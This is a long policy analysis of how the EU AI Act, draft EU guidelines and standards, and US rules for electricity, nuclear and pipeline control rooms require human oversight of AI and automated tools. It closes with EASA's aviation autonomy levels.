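Under Article 26, deployers must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The law firm Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) also lists duties to monitor the system's operation and, if it presents a risk, to inform those concerned and suspend its use. A grid company can only practically suspend a tool if its operators can still do the job without it, so the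 duty indirectly gives the company a reason to maintain their skills.

Together, the two articles cover most of the conditions for meaningful oversight. Article 14 deals with information and the means to intervene, and Article 26 with competence and authority. Neither mentions the overseer's time, although "support" and "context of use" could both be read to include it. The omission matters because Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's measures (activeMind.legal, *Article 26*).

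Suppose the provider specifies one trained operator per control room, and the grid company, as deployer, assigns a suitable person but also gives her other work. Both companies can show that a competent overseer has a working override, yet she may respond too late if two lines overload at once. To prevent this, the provider would have to state how quickly someone must respond and how many cases one person can handle, and the grid company would have to staff the room accordingly.

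### Which infrastructure AI counts as high-risk

None of this applies unless the system is high-risk. In May 2026 the Commission published its interpretation of that test for consultation, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). For infrastructure, a system must meet three conditions together, as the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) sets out:

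- its provider intends it as a safety component
- it helps to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or a water, gas, heating or electricity supply
- a member state has designated the organisation using it as a critical entity

The condition about use is fairly broad in electricity. It covers generation, transmission, distribution, storage, market operation and demand response, in which customers adjust their consumption to help the grid. But the Commission leaves out oil, hydrogen and AI safety components in nuclear energy production, although the electrical parts of a nuclear plant could be included. Railways, aviation, hospitals and banks are not on this list, though the 2022 directive on critical entities covers those sectors.

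Under that directive, a critical entity is a public or private body that a member state has identified as belonging to one of the listed categories, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)829*. Agence Europe's *Critical infrastructures; Commission publishes guidelines to help Member States implement 2022 directive* reports that most governments had yet to implement the directive in September 2025. McCann FitzGerald point out that the same AI system falls outside the high-risk category if the company using it has not been designated a critical entity. Two neighbouring distribution companies could therefore run identical software on similar networks, and only one would have to assign a competent overseer.

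This condition is also awkward for providers, who must classify a system before they sell it but may not know which customers are critical entities. The Commission says that a provider can choose to meet the high-risk requirements for any customer, and that a designated company can demand compliance in its purchasing documents without revealing its status. That may work for a large grid operator with a strong purchasing department, but it makes the duty depend on a contract negotiation. A provider that has sold only to undesignated companies will also have had little reason to prepare.

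#### A narrow reading of "safety component"

The safety component condition excludes more energy AI than any other condition. Under the definition that the European Commission interprets in the draft, a component is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. The Commission applies both criteria in the chapter on regulated products. For example, software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently has no safety function, but it is still a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or a fire.

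For infrastructure, the Commission focuses on protective function, and a system qualifies only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity against risks that would lead to physical harm or damage. Qualifying functions include detecting dangerous situations or maintenance needs, preventing or limiting harm, and supervising another safety system. AI that only informs, supports, organises or optimises does not qualify. An efficiency program in a boiler can therefore be high-risk because of what happens when it fails, but one for a whole grid is much less likely to be high-risk.

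Physical integrity is also a poor measure of harm on a grid, where relays can protect every line and power station from damage and still leave a city without electricity. In the draft's discussion of road traffic, the Commission excludes a system that may affect the availability of services because that system does not directly protect physical integrity. If the same reasoning were applied strictly to electricity, a blackout that damaged no equipment would count as minor, even though the Act's recitals mention danger to life and health on a large scale.

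### The electricity examples

The European Commission's examples show where it would draw the line. The table summarises the electricity examples, which also appear on the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page.

| Use of AI | High-risk? | Reason or purpose given |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding a site's perimeter with cameras, radar and drones | Yes | Directly protects physical integrity |
| Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions | Yes | The functions include load distribution, grid stability and shutdown |
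| Warning the control centre of impending outages | No | Precautionary, one of several safeguards, does not act by itself |
| Detecting anomalies in grid data for an operator to check, or as a basis for later improvements | No | Adds to the operator's decision-making |
| Forecasting demand to optimise the grid | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Forecasting grid imbalances, for example at 15-minute intervals | No | No direct link to potential harm |
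| Predicting consumption and giving recommendations as an assistant | No | No direct safety function |
| Monitoring grid computer networks for attacks | No | Serves cybersecurity only |
| Checking images of newly installed meters | No | No direct safety function |

The two kinds of anomaly detection are almost impossible to tell apart. Both examine data from a running grid and pass their findings to a person who makes the decision. The high-risk kind concerns "critical functions", but almost any anomaly that a grid operator would check urgently seems to involve load distribution or stability. A provider could probably describe the same product as either kind.

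The reason for excluding imbalance forecasts is also weak. The Commission accepts that a faulty forecast could mislead the grid operator and market participants, affect stability and disrupt the electricity supply. It still places the system outside the high-risk category because the link to harm is indirect. Most harm from a forecast is indirect, since somebody has to act on it first.

Some classifications in other sectors are also odd. A real-time translation tool for transport staff is high-risk because it helps control centres and drivers understand one another. Software that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water is high-risk too. A gas pipeline tool that predicts maintenance needs is not, because independent safety systems remain in place. Patrol robots in heating plants are excluded because they only detect problems and can't correct them, even though the Commission lists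 detecting dangerous situations as a safety function and the translation tool doesn't correct anything either.

Software for managing grid congestion during storms would be hard to classify on this basis. The tool that recommends splitting a substation supports decisions about load distribution, which suggests that it is high-risk. However, it also adds options for an operator who makes the final choice, which counts against that classification. GridOptions is hard to classify for the same reason, and none of the examples describes such a tool closely enough to settle the question.

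### When a human check takes a tool out of scope

According to the draft, human involvement doesn't affect whether a use falls within Annex III, and a provider can't make a system low-risk simply by requiring a person to take part. Yet the Commission excludes outage warnings partly because the software "does not act on itself" and the control centre decides what to do. It gives a similar reason for excluding one form of anomaly detection, in which a human operator checks the results.

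The Commission could reply that these tools have no direct safety function no matter who uses them, and that the operator is only part of the description. This defence is reasonable for demand forecasts, because separate systems keep the grid within its limits. It is less convincing for outage warnings, whose purpose is to prompt someone to prevent an outage.

The result is circular because a tool is exempt from the oversight duty when a person checks it, but the duty exists to ensure that person has the understanding, training and authority to check it properly. Under Article 14, automation bias needs particular attention in systems that provide information or recommendations. If the Commission excludes most such tools in the control room, that provision will rarely apply there.

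The draft is also inconsistent about how much influence a recommendation has. Article 6(3) of the Act lets a provider exempt an Annex III system that performs only narrow or preparatory work. In explaining that exemption, the Commission says that a system that produces a specific recommendation plays a "decisive role" and is not merely preparatory. In the electricity examples, however, advice to an operator just adds to her options. McCann FitzGerald expect the exemption to matter little for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects physical integrity does more than preparatory work. The Commission therefore gives recommendations more weight in the exemption test, which few infrastructure tools will reach, than in the test that keeps such tools out of Annex III.

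The Commission argues, in its example of outage warnings, that a false warning does not create an outage. That is usually true, although an operator who responds by shifting load to another line during a storm could make matters worse. The more important error is a missed warning. Suppose an operator without the tool would notice 70 of every 100 developing outages in time. The tool warns of 90, and she acts successfully on every warning. If she remains as watchful as before, she also catches seven of the ten that the tool misses, for a total of 97. If she comes to assume that no warning means no outage, she may catch only two of the ten, for a total of 92.

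The tool is well worth having in both cases, which supports the Commission's wish not to burden it with unnecessary rules. But in the second case, there are five outages that she would have prevented by staying alert. Training, a display of missing data and occasional practice without the tool might prevent some of them. Articles 14 and 26 would encourage such measures if they applied.

The Commission's argument about backup systems is better. It tells providers to consider whether a redundant system could prevent the harm, and a relay that disconnects an overloaded line limits the damage from bad advice. But the relay protects the line more reliably than it protects customers, so a backup should count only against the harm it prevents.

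The rules block some ways of avoiding the duty. The European Commission would assess several AI components as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision, so a company couldn't avoid the duty by splitting a high-risk product into parts that look harmless. A provider must also describe its system consistently in manuals, contracts and advertising. According to the general chapter of the Commission's draft, a deployer who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations. This might apply to a grid company that bought outage-warning software and connected it to its circuit breakers.

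The guidelines may still change. Consultation closed on 23 June 2026, and the Commission's page on critical infrastructure still refers readers to "draft Guidelines". Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) predicts that the final text will appear before the high-risk duties apply. The final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the article also predicts that market surveillance authorities will use them as a benchmark, so the authorities are unlikely to raise many objections to a provider who follows the electricity examples, unless a court disagrees.

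### Products that keep their own rules

Aviation and rail reach high-risk status through Annex I of the AI Act, which has two sections. AI in Section A products, such as lifts, pressure equipment and gas appliances, must meet the Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 14 on human oversight. Only a few provisions of the Act apply to Section B products, which include aircraft and trains, and Article 14 is not one of them. Oversight requirements for these products have to come from their own EU laws, which the Commission can adapt to take account of the Act.

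This makes the label "high-risk" misleading on its own. The Commission's example is AI in a train that monitors speed limits and prevents collisions and derailments. The system is clearly a safety component, but classifying it as high-risk does not make Article 14 apply to it.

Some energy AI can also come under the duty through Section A. The Commission's examples include software that monitors gas concentrations and triggers a shutdown in a potentially explosive atmosphere, and software that predicts runaway pressure and activates protective measures. If the product needs an independent conformity assessment, Article 14 can apply even if no government has designated the operator as a critical entity. A gas company might therefore have a stricter legal duty to oversee the AI in one pressure vessel than to oversee the AI that forecasts flows across its network.

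In 2026 the EU moved further towards separate rules when Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, shifted machinery from Section A to Section B. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that legislators were concerned that the machinery regulation and the AI Act might overlap, and that they called the change a "sectoral approach". The same regulation also amended the EU's aviation safety law. The AI Act thus sets a uniform standard for some uses of AI and refers to sector-specific standards for others.

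### When the duties start

No grid company has to comply with Article 14 yet. The amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, three days after its publication, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It postponed the high-risk duties as follows:

| Route to high-risk status | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, including electricity, gas, heating, water and road traffic | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
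| Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

*Digital Omnibus on AI* lists the delays as 16 and 12 months. McCann FitzGerald reads the amended rules as exempting Annex III systems already in use before 2 December 2027 unless their design changes significantly. Systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

Control room software often stays in service for many years, so this exemption could matter more than the postponement. A company that installs a high-risk tool in 2027 might run it into the 2030s without having to meet Article 14, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. That could discourage companies from improving a tool after reviewing its mistakes. There is also no record of enforcement from which to judge whether Article 14 makes infrastructure safer.

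### The draft standard on human oversight

Under Article 14, engineers have to work out what "effectively overseen" means in practice. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting standards to help providers comply with the Act. Once the EU's Official Journal publishes a reference to such a standard, a provider who follows it gets a presumption of conformity, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains. This means authorities start by assuming that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

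The draft on human oversight is prEN 18229-3:2026. Its contents list, which appears in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) by DIN, the German standards institute, includes several subjects that Article 14 leaves open. One clause is titled "Reaction timeframe" and another "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". The drafters have therefore recognised that there can be too little time for a person to intervene live, but the headings do not specify how short that time must be or what must replace the human overseer. A clause on "Overload and conflict" may be relevant to the operator with two overloaded lines.

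The draft has three categories of oversight measure: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Retrospective review corresponds to review afterwards. The other two seem closest to supervision with override, and it is sensible to separate them because waiting for an alarm is a different task from watching a screen. Bainbridge's evidence on vigilance suggests that continuous monitoring will be the hardest to sustain. None of the three titles mentions approval before action or limits set in advance, though other clauses in the draft may cover them.

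On automation bias, Article 14 requires only that the overseer can remain aware of the tendency, and knowing about a bias does not necessarily remove it. A test could show whether operators catch the system's errors, but its value would depend on details such as who takes part, how rare the errors are and whether the participants are also doing their normal work.

Other headings cover disregarding, overriding and reversing outputs, moving to a safe state, and limits on the residual risk left to the deployer's measures. Those limits affect how far a provider may rely on the customer's staff to make up for weaknesses in the product. The same standard would apply to employment software and grid software, so much would still depend on how each provider defines its risk scenarios.

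The draft does not yet provide a presumption of conformity. DIN published it on 7 August 2026, with a public enquiry ending on 7 October, and still lists it as a draft in its catalogue. The committee has to deal with the comments before the standards bodies can adopt a final version, so the wording may change.

### Guidance outside the EU

Governments elsewhere have also issued cross-sector advice, though with less legal force. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Its four principles for owners and operators of critical infrastructure are to understand AI, consider carefully whether to use it in operational technology, establish governance and assurance, and build in oversight and failsafes.

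The agencies want people to remain responsible for functional safety and AI systems to fail without disrupting critical operations. They also strongly advise against relying on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for safety decisions. The guidance is voluntary, but it is relevant even if a company is not a designated critical entity or its software is not a safety component. A company can therefore apply it to an outage-warning tool that the European Commission would exclude.

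The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers AI in any sector. It recommends that organisations define who is responsible for oversight, document how oversight works, and have a way to override or deactivate a system that performs inconsistently with its intended use. NIST also uses "profiles" to adapt the framework to particular settings. The framework is voluntary and leaves each organisation to decide how quickly a person must be able to intervene, so a utility that wants a time limit for its control room has to work one out from its own equipment and staffing.

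## Rules written for electricity, nuclear power and pipelines

An energy company that installs AI in a control room must also follow its industry's operating rules, most of which predate modern AI. These rules are more specific than the EU AI Act about who must be on shift and, in some cases, how quickly someone must act. They differ widely between electricity, nuclear power and pipelines, even within the United States, where each industry has its own federal regulator.

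### A certified operator at every grid desk

NERC writes mandatory reliability standards for the North American grid, and in the United States the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves and enforces them. The standards place duties on organisations such as transmission operators, balancing authorities (which match generation with demand) and reliability coordinators (which oversee a wider region and can give orders to the other two). The standards use "Transmission Operator" to mean a company and "System Operator" to mean the person at the control desk.

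NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* (PER-003) requires reliability coordinators, balancing authorities and transmission operators to staff their real-time positions with operators who hold a valid NERC certificate. A transmission company's operators must show competence in five areas, including protection and control, voltage, and emergency operations, while a reliability coordinator's operators must show competence in eight. None of the areas is automation or software. Companies must keep schedules or logs showing who worked at each position, and NERC classes any failure to staff a position with a certified person as severe.

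However, the company itself draws up the list of positions, and PER-003 does not limit hours or workload. The operator with two overloaded lines and a ringing telephone could be alone at her desk without the company breaching the standard.

A footnote allows people without a certificate to perform reliability tasks only under the direct supervision of a certified operator stationed at that position, who keeps ultimate responsibility. This would be a sensible model for AI, which may be good at a task but cannot be held responsible for it. But the footnote covers "personnel", so it neither permits nor forbids using software for the same work. A company whose software opened breakers while a certified operator sat at the desk would apparently satisfy PER-003 even if she was not supervising it.

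Training has its own standard, PER-005. FERC's *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard* (2014) recounts the commission's earlier requests, which included a systematic method for designing training and the use of simulators by organisations that control a significant share of load and generation. FERC had also told NERC to consider requiring training for the staff who support the control room's software. That request matters more now because those staff may be the only people in the company who know how an AI tool fails.

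### Authority and time limits on the grid

NERC's *Transmission Operations*, or TOP-001, requires a transmission operator to keep its area reliable, either by acting itself or by issuing "Operating Instructions" to others. Power stations, distribution companies and balancing authorities must comply unless the action is physically impossible or would breach safety, equipment or legal requirements. Under NERC's *Reliability Coordination* (2017), they and the transmission operator have the same duty to follow the reliability coordinator's instructions. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard IRO-001-4* (2019) traces the wording to FERC's view that such instructions should be mandatory at all times, not only in emergencies.

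NERC's glossary defines an Operating Instruction as a command by operating personnel and excludes a discussion of options. A recommendation on a screen is therefore not an Operating Instruction and, on a plain reading, neither is a command that software sends by itself. Power stations do follow automatic signals, but usually because market rules or contracts require it. If an AI tool ordered a station to cut its output in an emergency, the station's duty to comply under TOP-001 would depend on whether a person had adopted the order.

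Where a company needs somebody else to act, the standards come close to requiring approval before action. They are much looser about the company's own breakers. The company has to act, but TOP-001 does not require a person to decide on or carry out the switching.

The only power that TOP-001 explicitly requires companies to give system operators is a narrower one, the authority to approve planned outages and maintenance of control equipment, monitoring tools and the communication links between companies. If an AI tool is part of the monitoring, this plausibly lets the operator refuse an update that would take the tool offline during a storm, but it gives her no say in whether the updated model is good enough to use.

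Most of the deadlines are measured in minutes. A transmission operator must ensure that the grid's condition is assessed at least every 30 minutes. It must also respect "interconnection reliability operating limits", whose breach could lead to instability or cascading blackouts. Each of these limits has a maximum time for which the operator may exceed it, which NERC caps at 30 minutes. If the operator breaches other operating limits, it must start its plan for dealing with the breach, but TOP-001 sets no deadline for finishing.

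The half-hourly assessment alone would not keep the storm-hit line in service. If the company completes one at 14:00 and the overload begins at 14:01, a line that tolerates 15 minutes of overload will disconnect at 14:16, before the next assessment is due at 14:30. The alarm has to come from routine monitoring, which TOP-001 requires separately.

Another provision of TOP-001 could prove useful for AI. It requires a company to work to the more restrictive limit when two sources give different operating limits. Some new software estimates how much current a line can carry in the present weather, and the estimate is often higher than the line's fixed rating. If a neighbouring company still used the fixed rating, TOP-001 would seem to require both companies to work to that lower figure until they agreed on a new one.

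NERC already has rules for automation that acts without anyone's approval. A remedial action scheme detects a predetermined condition, such as the loss of two particular lines, and takes a corrective step, such as disconnecting a power station. Under the PRC-012 standard, the reliability coordinator reviews a scheme before it enters service, planners re-evaluate it at least every five years, and its owners have 120 days to analyse each operation or failure to operate. This combines limits set in advance with review afterwards. A learning system that selects its own response fits these rules poorly because it has no list of predetermined conditions and actions for reviewers to check.

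Recent events have added to the problems that operators cannot handle in real time. *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026* (2026), from ReliabilityFirst, one of NERC's regional bodies, describes an alert about large computing loads. NERC had seen such customers cut their demand or cause oscillations within seconds, "leaving little or no room for real-time responses". NERC ordered seven actions in areas such as modelling, commissioning and protection, and people have to carry out most of them well before a disturbance.

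### What the electricity standards leave unsaid about AI

Neither PER-003 nor TOP-001 mentions AI. According to a commentary on Energy Central, a website for utility professionals, NERC's cybersecurity standards do not mention it either, because NERC drafted almost all of them before generative AI became prominent.

The security standards may still restrict AI more than the staffing rules do. Mondaq (2026), in a legal article for power generators, notes that any system with access to important grid control equipment must meet strict requirements for access, change management and vulnerability assessment. A company that updates a model often, for example by retraining it every night, may struggle to meet them because each update in effect changes the system. These requirements do limit AI, but they are meant to keep out attackers and untested changes, and meeting them does not establish that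 an operator can catch a bad recommendation.

Mondaq also raises the question of whether a company would face the same enforcement for a violation caused by AI as for one caused by a human decision. Under TOP-001 it seems that it would, since the duties fall on the company however it makes its decisions. FERC has taken this position on energy trading. Baker Botts' *For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance Guidance* (2026) reports that reliance on AI is no defence to a charge of market manipulation, and that FERC recommends regular back-testing and audits of AI trading strategies. That guidance covers markets, where an auditor can examine a bad trade afterwards, but does not cover decisions in the control room.

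NERC's statements on AI have been mostly encouraging. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, written for the US Department of Energy, concentrates on how AI could support reliability as the grid changes. The regional bodies are more cautious. Dziho (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation for the Texas reliability body, describes AI as a tool and not a replacement for operators. He advises that people review AI's recommendations and wants companies to fit AI into NERC's existing framework.

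One of Dziho's teaching examples shows why a reviewer would have to check the places a model doesn't flag. He trained a model to flag places on a local network where voltage was likely to stray too far from normal. It was right in 38 of 45 test cases, or 84%, but it missed 5 of the 21 places that were at risk. An operator who reviewed only the flagged places would see 16 correct warnings and two false alarms, and would have no reason to doubt the tool. The data came from a single snapshot with artificial thresholds, so the error rate is weak evidence of how commercial products perform.

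The US electricity industry has started to write its own guidance. EPRI (2026), its research institute, announced an initiative called SAFERai.power in August. EPRI plans to produce a framework with autonomy levels and tiers of use, templates for evidence from providers and deployers, and an open-source assessment tool. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* lists NERC, several grid operators, Microsoft and NVIDIA among the founding members. NERC's participation could help the framework spread, but companies that sell AI will also help define when it is ready for use.

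### State commissions and Ofgem

State utility commissions regulate much of what US utilities do closer to the customer, including what utilities may charge for. Mondaq found in August 2026 that no state commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations. It identified Arizona as the only state with a formal examination of the subject.

Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opened that inquiry on 24 March 2026, under docket AU-00000A-26-0060. Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson Opens Formal Inquiry* (2026) asks electricity, gas and larger water companies how they use AI, including for forecasting, storm response and buying equipment. EEPower's *Arizona’s AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need To Prove* (2026) advises utilities across the country to start documenting their use of AI now. That is reasonable advice, but the commission has asked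 only for information and has not proposed an oversight duty. Mondaq expected a workshop in October, but in its notice the commission promises only to hold one before the end of the year.

Arizona may not be quite as alone as Mondaq suggests. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that New York has audited utilities' use of AI and found a risk in their "growing dependency" on it. An audit can expose weak oversight at particular companies, but it doesn't give other companies guidance.

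Great Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, has also decided against new binding rules, but it has explained how companies should apply existing ones. Pinsent Masons' *AI will transform the energy industry in time* describes Ofgem's draft guidance as encouraging safe, secure, fair and sustainable use of AI with little added regulatory burden. Ofgem considered existing law sufficient and promised to keep the question under review. It published the final guidance in May 2025. A British grid company therefore has official guidance on good practice that its American counterpart lacks, but neither has a rule on how much time an operator should get to check an AI recommendation.

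### Licensed operators at the reactor controls

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) specifies who must be on shift and where they must be. Under section 50.54 of its regulations, a site with one operating reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on each shift. A senior operator must be in the control room at all times, and another licensed person must be at the controls.

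The NRC examines and licenses these operators itself. To keep a licence active, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. This only partly guards against the loss of skill that Bainbridge described, because an operator can spend a quiet shift only monitoring, so the NRC also requires continuing training and an annual operating test.

Only licensed operators may manipulate a reactor's controls, which the NRC defines as equipment that directly affects the reactor's power or reactivity (roughly, whether the chain reaction is growing or shrinking). Anyone who uses other equipment that may affect reactivity needs the knowledge and consent of the operator at the controls. NERC has no comparable rule for software that switches a company's own breakers. But nuclear operators already consent to automatic controllers by putting them into service,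 without approving each adjustment. The supplier of an AI controller could ask for the same standing consent, and the NRC's regulation doesn't specify how well the operator must understand the system before consenting.

In an emergency, a nuclear plant may depart from its licence conditions if public safety immediately requires it and no permitted action is obviously adequate. A senior operator must approve the departure first. Software that followed the licence perfectly could not replace this judgement, because the judgement is needed when following the licence would be wrong.

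US nuclear rules deliberately make it easier for an operator to shut a reactor down than to stop a shutdown. IEEE 603, an engineering standard that the NRC has written into its regulations, requires a way for operators to start protective actions by hand. Once a protective action starts, it must run to completion, and returning the system to normal takes a separate, deliberate step. The EU AI Act's general power to override an output doesn't distinguish between starting a protective action and stopping one. The nuclear approach is better for a reactor, because shutdown is usually the way to a safe state.

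#### When a safety analysis may count on a person

Nuclear engineers have long had to decide how soon a safety analysis may assume that an operator will act. German nuclear standards generally require automatic systems to control an accident for the first 30 minutes, so that operators don't have to act by hand. Engineers often call this the 30-minute rule, but it isn't universal.

The American Nuclear Society's standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, sets the earliest time at which operator action can be credited using separate allowances for steps such as diagnosing the event and operating the equipment, so the time varies with the event and the task. NRC guidance on digital protection systems instead uses 30 minutes as a threshold for closer review. If the time available exceeds the time operators need by less than 30 minutes, NRC staff give the manual action a more focused review. An action that takes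 10 minutes when 25 are available would get the closer review but could still be acceptable.

By this measure, the overloaded power line would need a close look, since the operator has only four minutes to spare. A nuclear plant that wants to replace an automatic safety action with a manual one must justify the change, usually with timed simulator trials. Grid companies have no equivalent obligation to show in advance that each manual response will fit the time available.

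Some newer reactor designs avoid the problem by slowing the accident down. Westinghouse's AP1000 relies on gravity and natural circulation for emergency cooling, so its core should stay cool for 72 hours without operator action after the accidents it is designed for.

#### The NRC's levels of AI autonomy

The NRC's AI strategic plan, published in 2023, sets out five "notional" levels. The last column below relates them to the forms of oversight in a control room.

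| NRC level | Who decides and acts | Nearest form of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People, without AI | None needed for AI |
| 1, insight | People, with AI help that does not affect safety, security or control | Ordinary checking of a tool |
| 2, collaboration | People vet and carry out AI recommendations that could affect the plant | Approval before action |
| 3, operation | AI decides and acts under human oversight | Supervision with override |
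| 4, fully autonomous | AI operates without relying on human intervention | Limits set in advance |

In the NRC's plan, the step from level 1 to level 2 depends on what the advice could affect, while the later steps depend on how much the machine does. Mixing the two criteria is untidy, but it keeps a recommendation that could affect the plant at the higher level even though a person makes the final decision. The European Commission's draft guidelines risk getting this wrong. The NRC's levels are a planning aid, and reaching one does not trigger a legal duty.

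In September 2024, the NRC and its Canadian and British counterparts published a joint paper on AI in nuclear applications. It recommends more care as the consequences of failure and the system's autonomy increase, and it covers human factors as well as the software's design and maintenance. The regulators want developers to start from established nuclear safety practice because no mature nuclear standard for AI exists. The paper creates no requirements, so a large reactor still needs its licensed operators in the control room, whatever the AI's level of autonomy.

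#### Fewer operators, or operators elsewhere

Small and advanced reactors have challenged the staffing rules more than AI has so far. NuScale, an American reactor developer, proposed running a dozen small reactors from one control room, an arrangement the NRC's standard staffing table was not written for. In 2021 the agency accepted NuScale's plan for three licensed operators to run up to 12 reactors. NuScale had tested crews in a simulator, and its design needs little or no prompt human action after an accident.

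The NRC's October 2024 proposal for a new licensing framework, Part 53, extends this reasoning. Operators at a plant that could handle accidents without human help might work under a simpler "general licence". They would still need to receive plant data and be able to shut down the reactor immediately from wherever they were, which could allow remote operation. The proposal would also let the reactor follow electricity demand if a qualified person or an automatic system could block unsafe requests, so a machine could do a job that requires an operator's consent at existing plants.

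These provisions base staffing on what the reactor needs people to do, so they follow the time test more closely than a fixed crew size does. They also depend heavily on the safety analysis being right. A May 2025 executive order required the NRC to finish a wider revision of its regulations by November 2026, and the staffing rules may change again.

### Workload and fatigue in pipeline control rooms

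The US Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration has almost identical control room rules for gas pipelines (section 192.631 of the federal regulations) and for pipelines carrying oil and other hazardous liquids (section 195.446). The rules apply where a controller monitors and operates a pipeline remotely through a computer system. Many small gas distributors have to follow only the parts on fatigue and compliance.

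The pipeline rules require neither a minimum crew nor a government licence. The company must train and qualify its controllers, and define what each may decide in normal, abnormal and emergency conditions. It must also define the role and qualifications of anyone else who can direct or overrule a controller's technical actions. This provision is written as if only a person would overrule a controller. If software could reopen a valve that a controller had closed, the company would have to decide for itself where that software belonged in the chain of authority.

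Pipeline regulators pay more attention than NERC to whether controllers are fit to respond. Companies must cap controllers' working hours and schedule shifts that leave enough time off for eight hours of continuous sleep. They must also record shift changes and handovers of responsibility, so that incoming controllers can find out what their colleagues were doing.

The provision most relevant to AI requires companies to review the content and volume of activity reaching each controller at least once a year, to make sure that she has enough time to analyse and react to alarms. A company that added an AI tool making 40 recommendations a shift would have to include the work of checking them in this review. An annual review could still miss short peaks in workload, such as when several alarms arrive together.

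Companies must also check every month for safety-related points that have produced false alarms or whose alarms were switched off for longer than maintenance required. AI that filtered out alarms it classed as unimportant could reduce the controller's workload but leave more silenced alarms for someone to check.

On some newer pipelines, the company must close the required valves as soon as practicable after a rupture, and within 30 minutes of identifying it. The 30 minutes start at identification, so if a controller spends an hour deciding whether a pressure drop is real, that hour does not count. AI leak detection could help most during this period before identification. Oil pipeline companies that use leak detection software already have to follow an industry standard, API RP 1130, which covers testing and controller training.

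The two control room sections do not mention AI, but they require companies to coordinate with control room staff on changes that could affect operations there. This requirement would cover most AI tools.

### Where the three sets of rules meet

A nuclear power station has to follow two of these rulebooks at once. Suppose software at a grid company finds that a line will overload unless the station cuts its output by 200 MW in the next ten minutes. The grid company could open its own breaker automatically without breaching TOP-001, but a request to the station is binding only if a system operator issues it herself. A licensed operator at the station must then consent to the change in reactor power, and the station may refuse if the cut would breach a safety or regulatory requirement. If a gas-fired station made the cut instead, no federal reactor licence would be involved, but the controller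 of the pipeline supplying it might have to deal with the unused gas. The rules for pipeline controllers regulate sleep and workload more closely than the rules for grid operators do.

The physical processes justify some of these differences. A reactor has a safe shutdown state that a grid lacks, and its worst accident is much more serious than an ordinary line overload. But no obvious engineering reason explains why a pipeline company must check whether its controllers have time to respond to alarms, while PER-003 and TOP-001 don't require this of a grid company. The nature of electricity also doesn't explain why NERC certifies operators' knowledge of voltage but not their ability to judge the software that increasingly advises them on it.

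| | Electricity (NERC) | Nuclear power (NRC) | Pipelines (US federal rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human role** | Certified person at each real-time position; the company must act, and its operators' instructions bind others | Senior operator in the control room and a licensed person at the controls; consent for anything that may affect reactivity | Controller with authority that the company defines; no minimum crew |
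| **Timing** | Assessment every 30 minutes; at most 30 minutes beyond the most critical limits | Automatic protection first; manual action counts only if analysis shows enough time | Enough time to react to alarms, checked yearly; on some newer lines, valves closed within 30 minutes of identifying a rupture |
| **Competence** | NERC certificate and continuing training; no test of skill with AI | Federal licence, minimum shifts each quarter, annual operating test | Company training and qualification; limits on fatigue |
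| **Treatment of AI** | Not mentioned in the operating standards; cybersecurity rules apply indirectly | Notional autonomy levels and joint international advice, neither binding | Not mentioned in the control room rules; a software standard covers leak detection on oil pipelines |

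## Rules written for aviation, rail, finance and water

Regulators in aviation, rail, finance and water have also decided how far people must be able to intervene in automatic systems, and their requirements differ widely. European aviation has gone furthest of the four in writing requirements specifically for AI. Railways and trading firms have rules for automation that apply whether or not the software uses AI. The water industry's main rules for operators and guidance on unattended plants do not address AI.

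### Aviation levels based on authority

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft designs and drafts the EU's aviation safety rules. In a March 2024 concept paper, EASA sorts AI systems into three levels by how much authority the "end user", such as a pilot or controller, keeps. It defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval.

| Level | What the AI system does | End user's authority | Example |
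|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Organises information or makes predictions from it | Full | Sorting incoming data for a pilot |
| 1B, assistance | Suggests options for the user to choose from | Full | Proposing a radio frequency |
| 2A, cooperation | Decides or acts, while the user can check every decision and intervene in every action | Full | Automatic landing that the pilot can abandon |
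| 2B, collaboration | Shares the work and takes some decisions itself | Partial | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts, while the user can override it for safety after an alert | Limited | A fleet of drones with one supervisor |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | Decides and acts with no user involved | None | None given |

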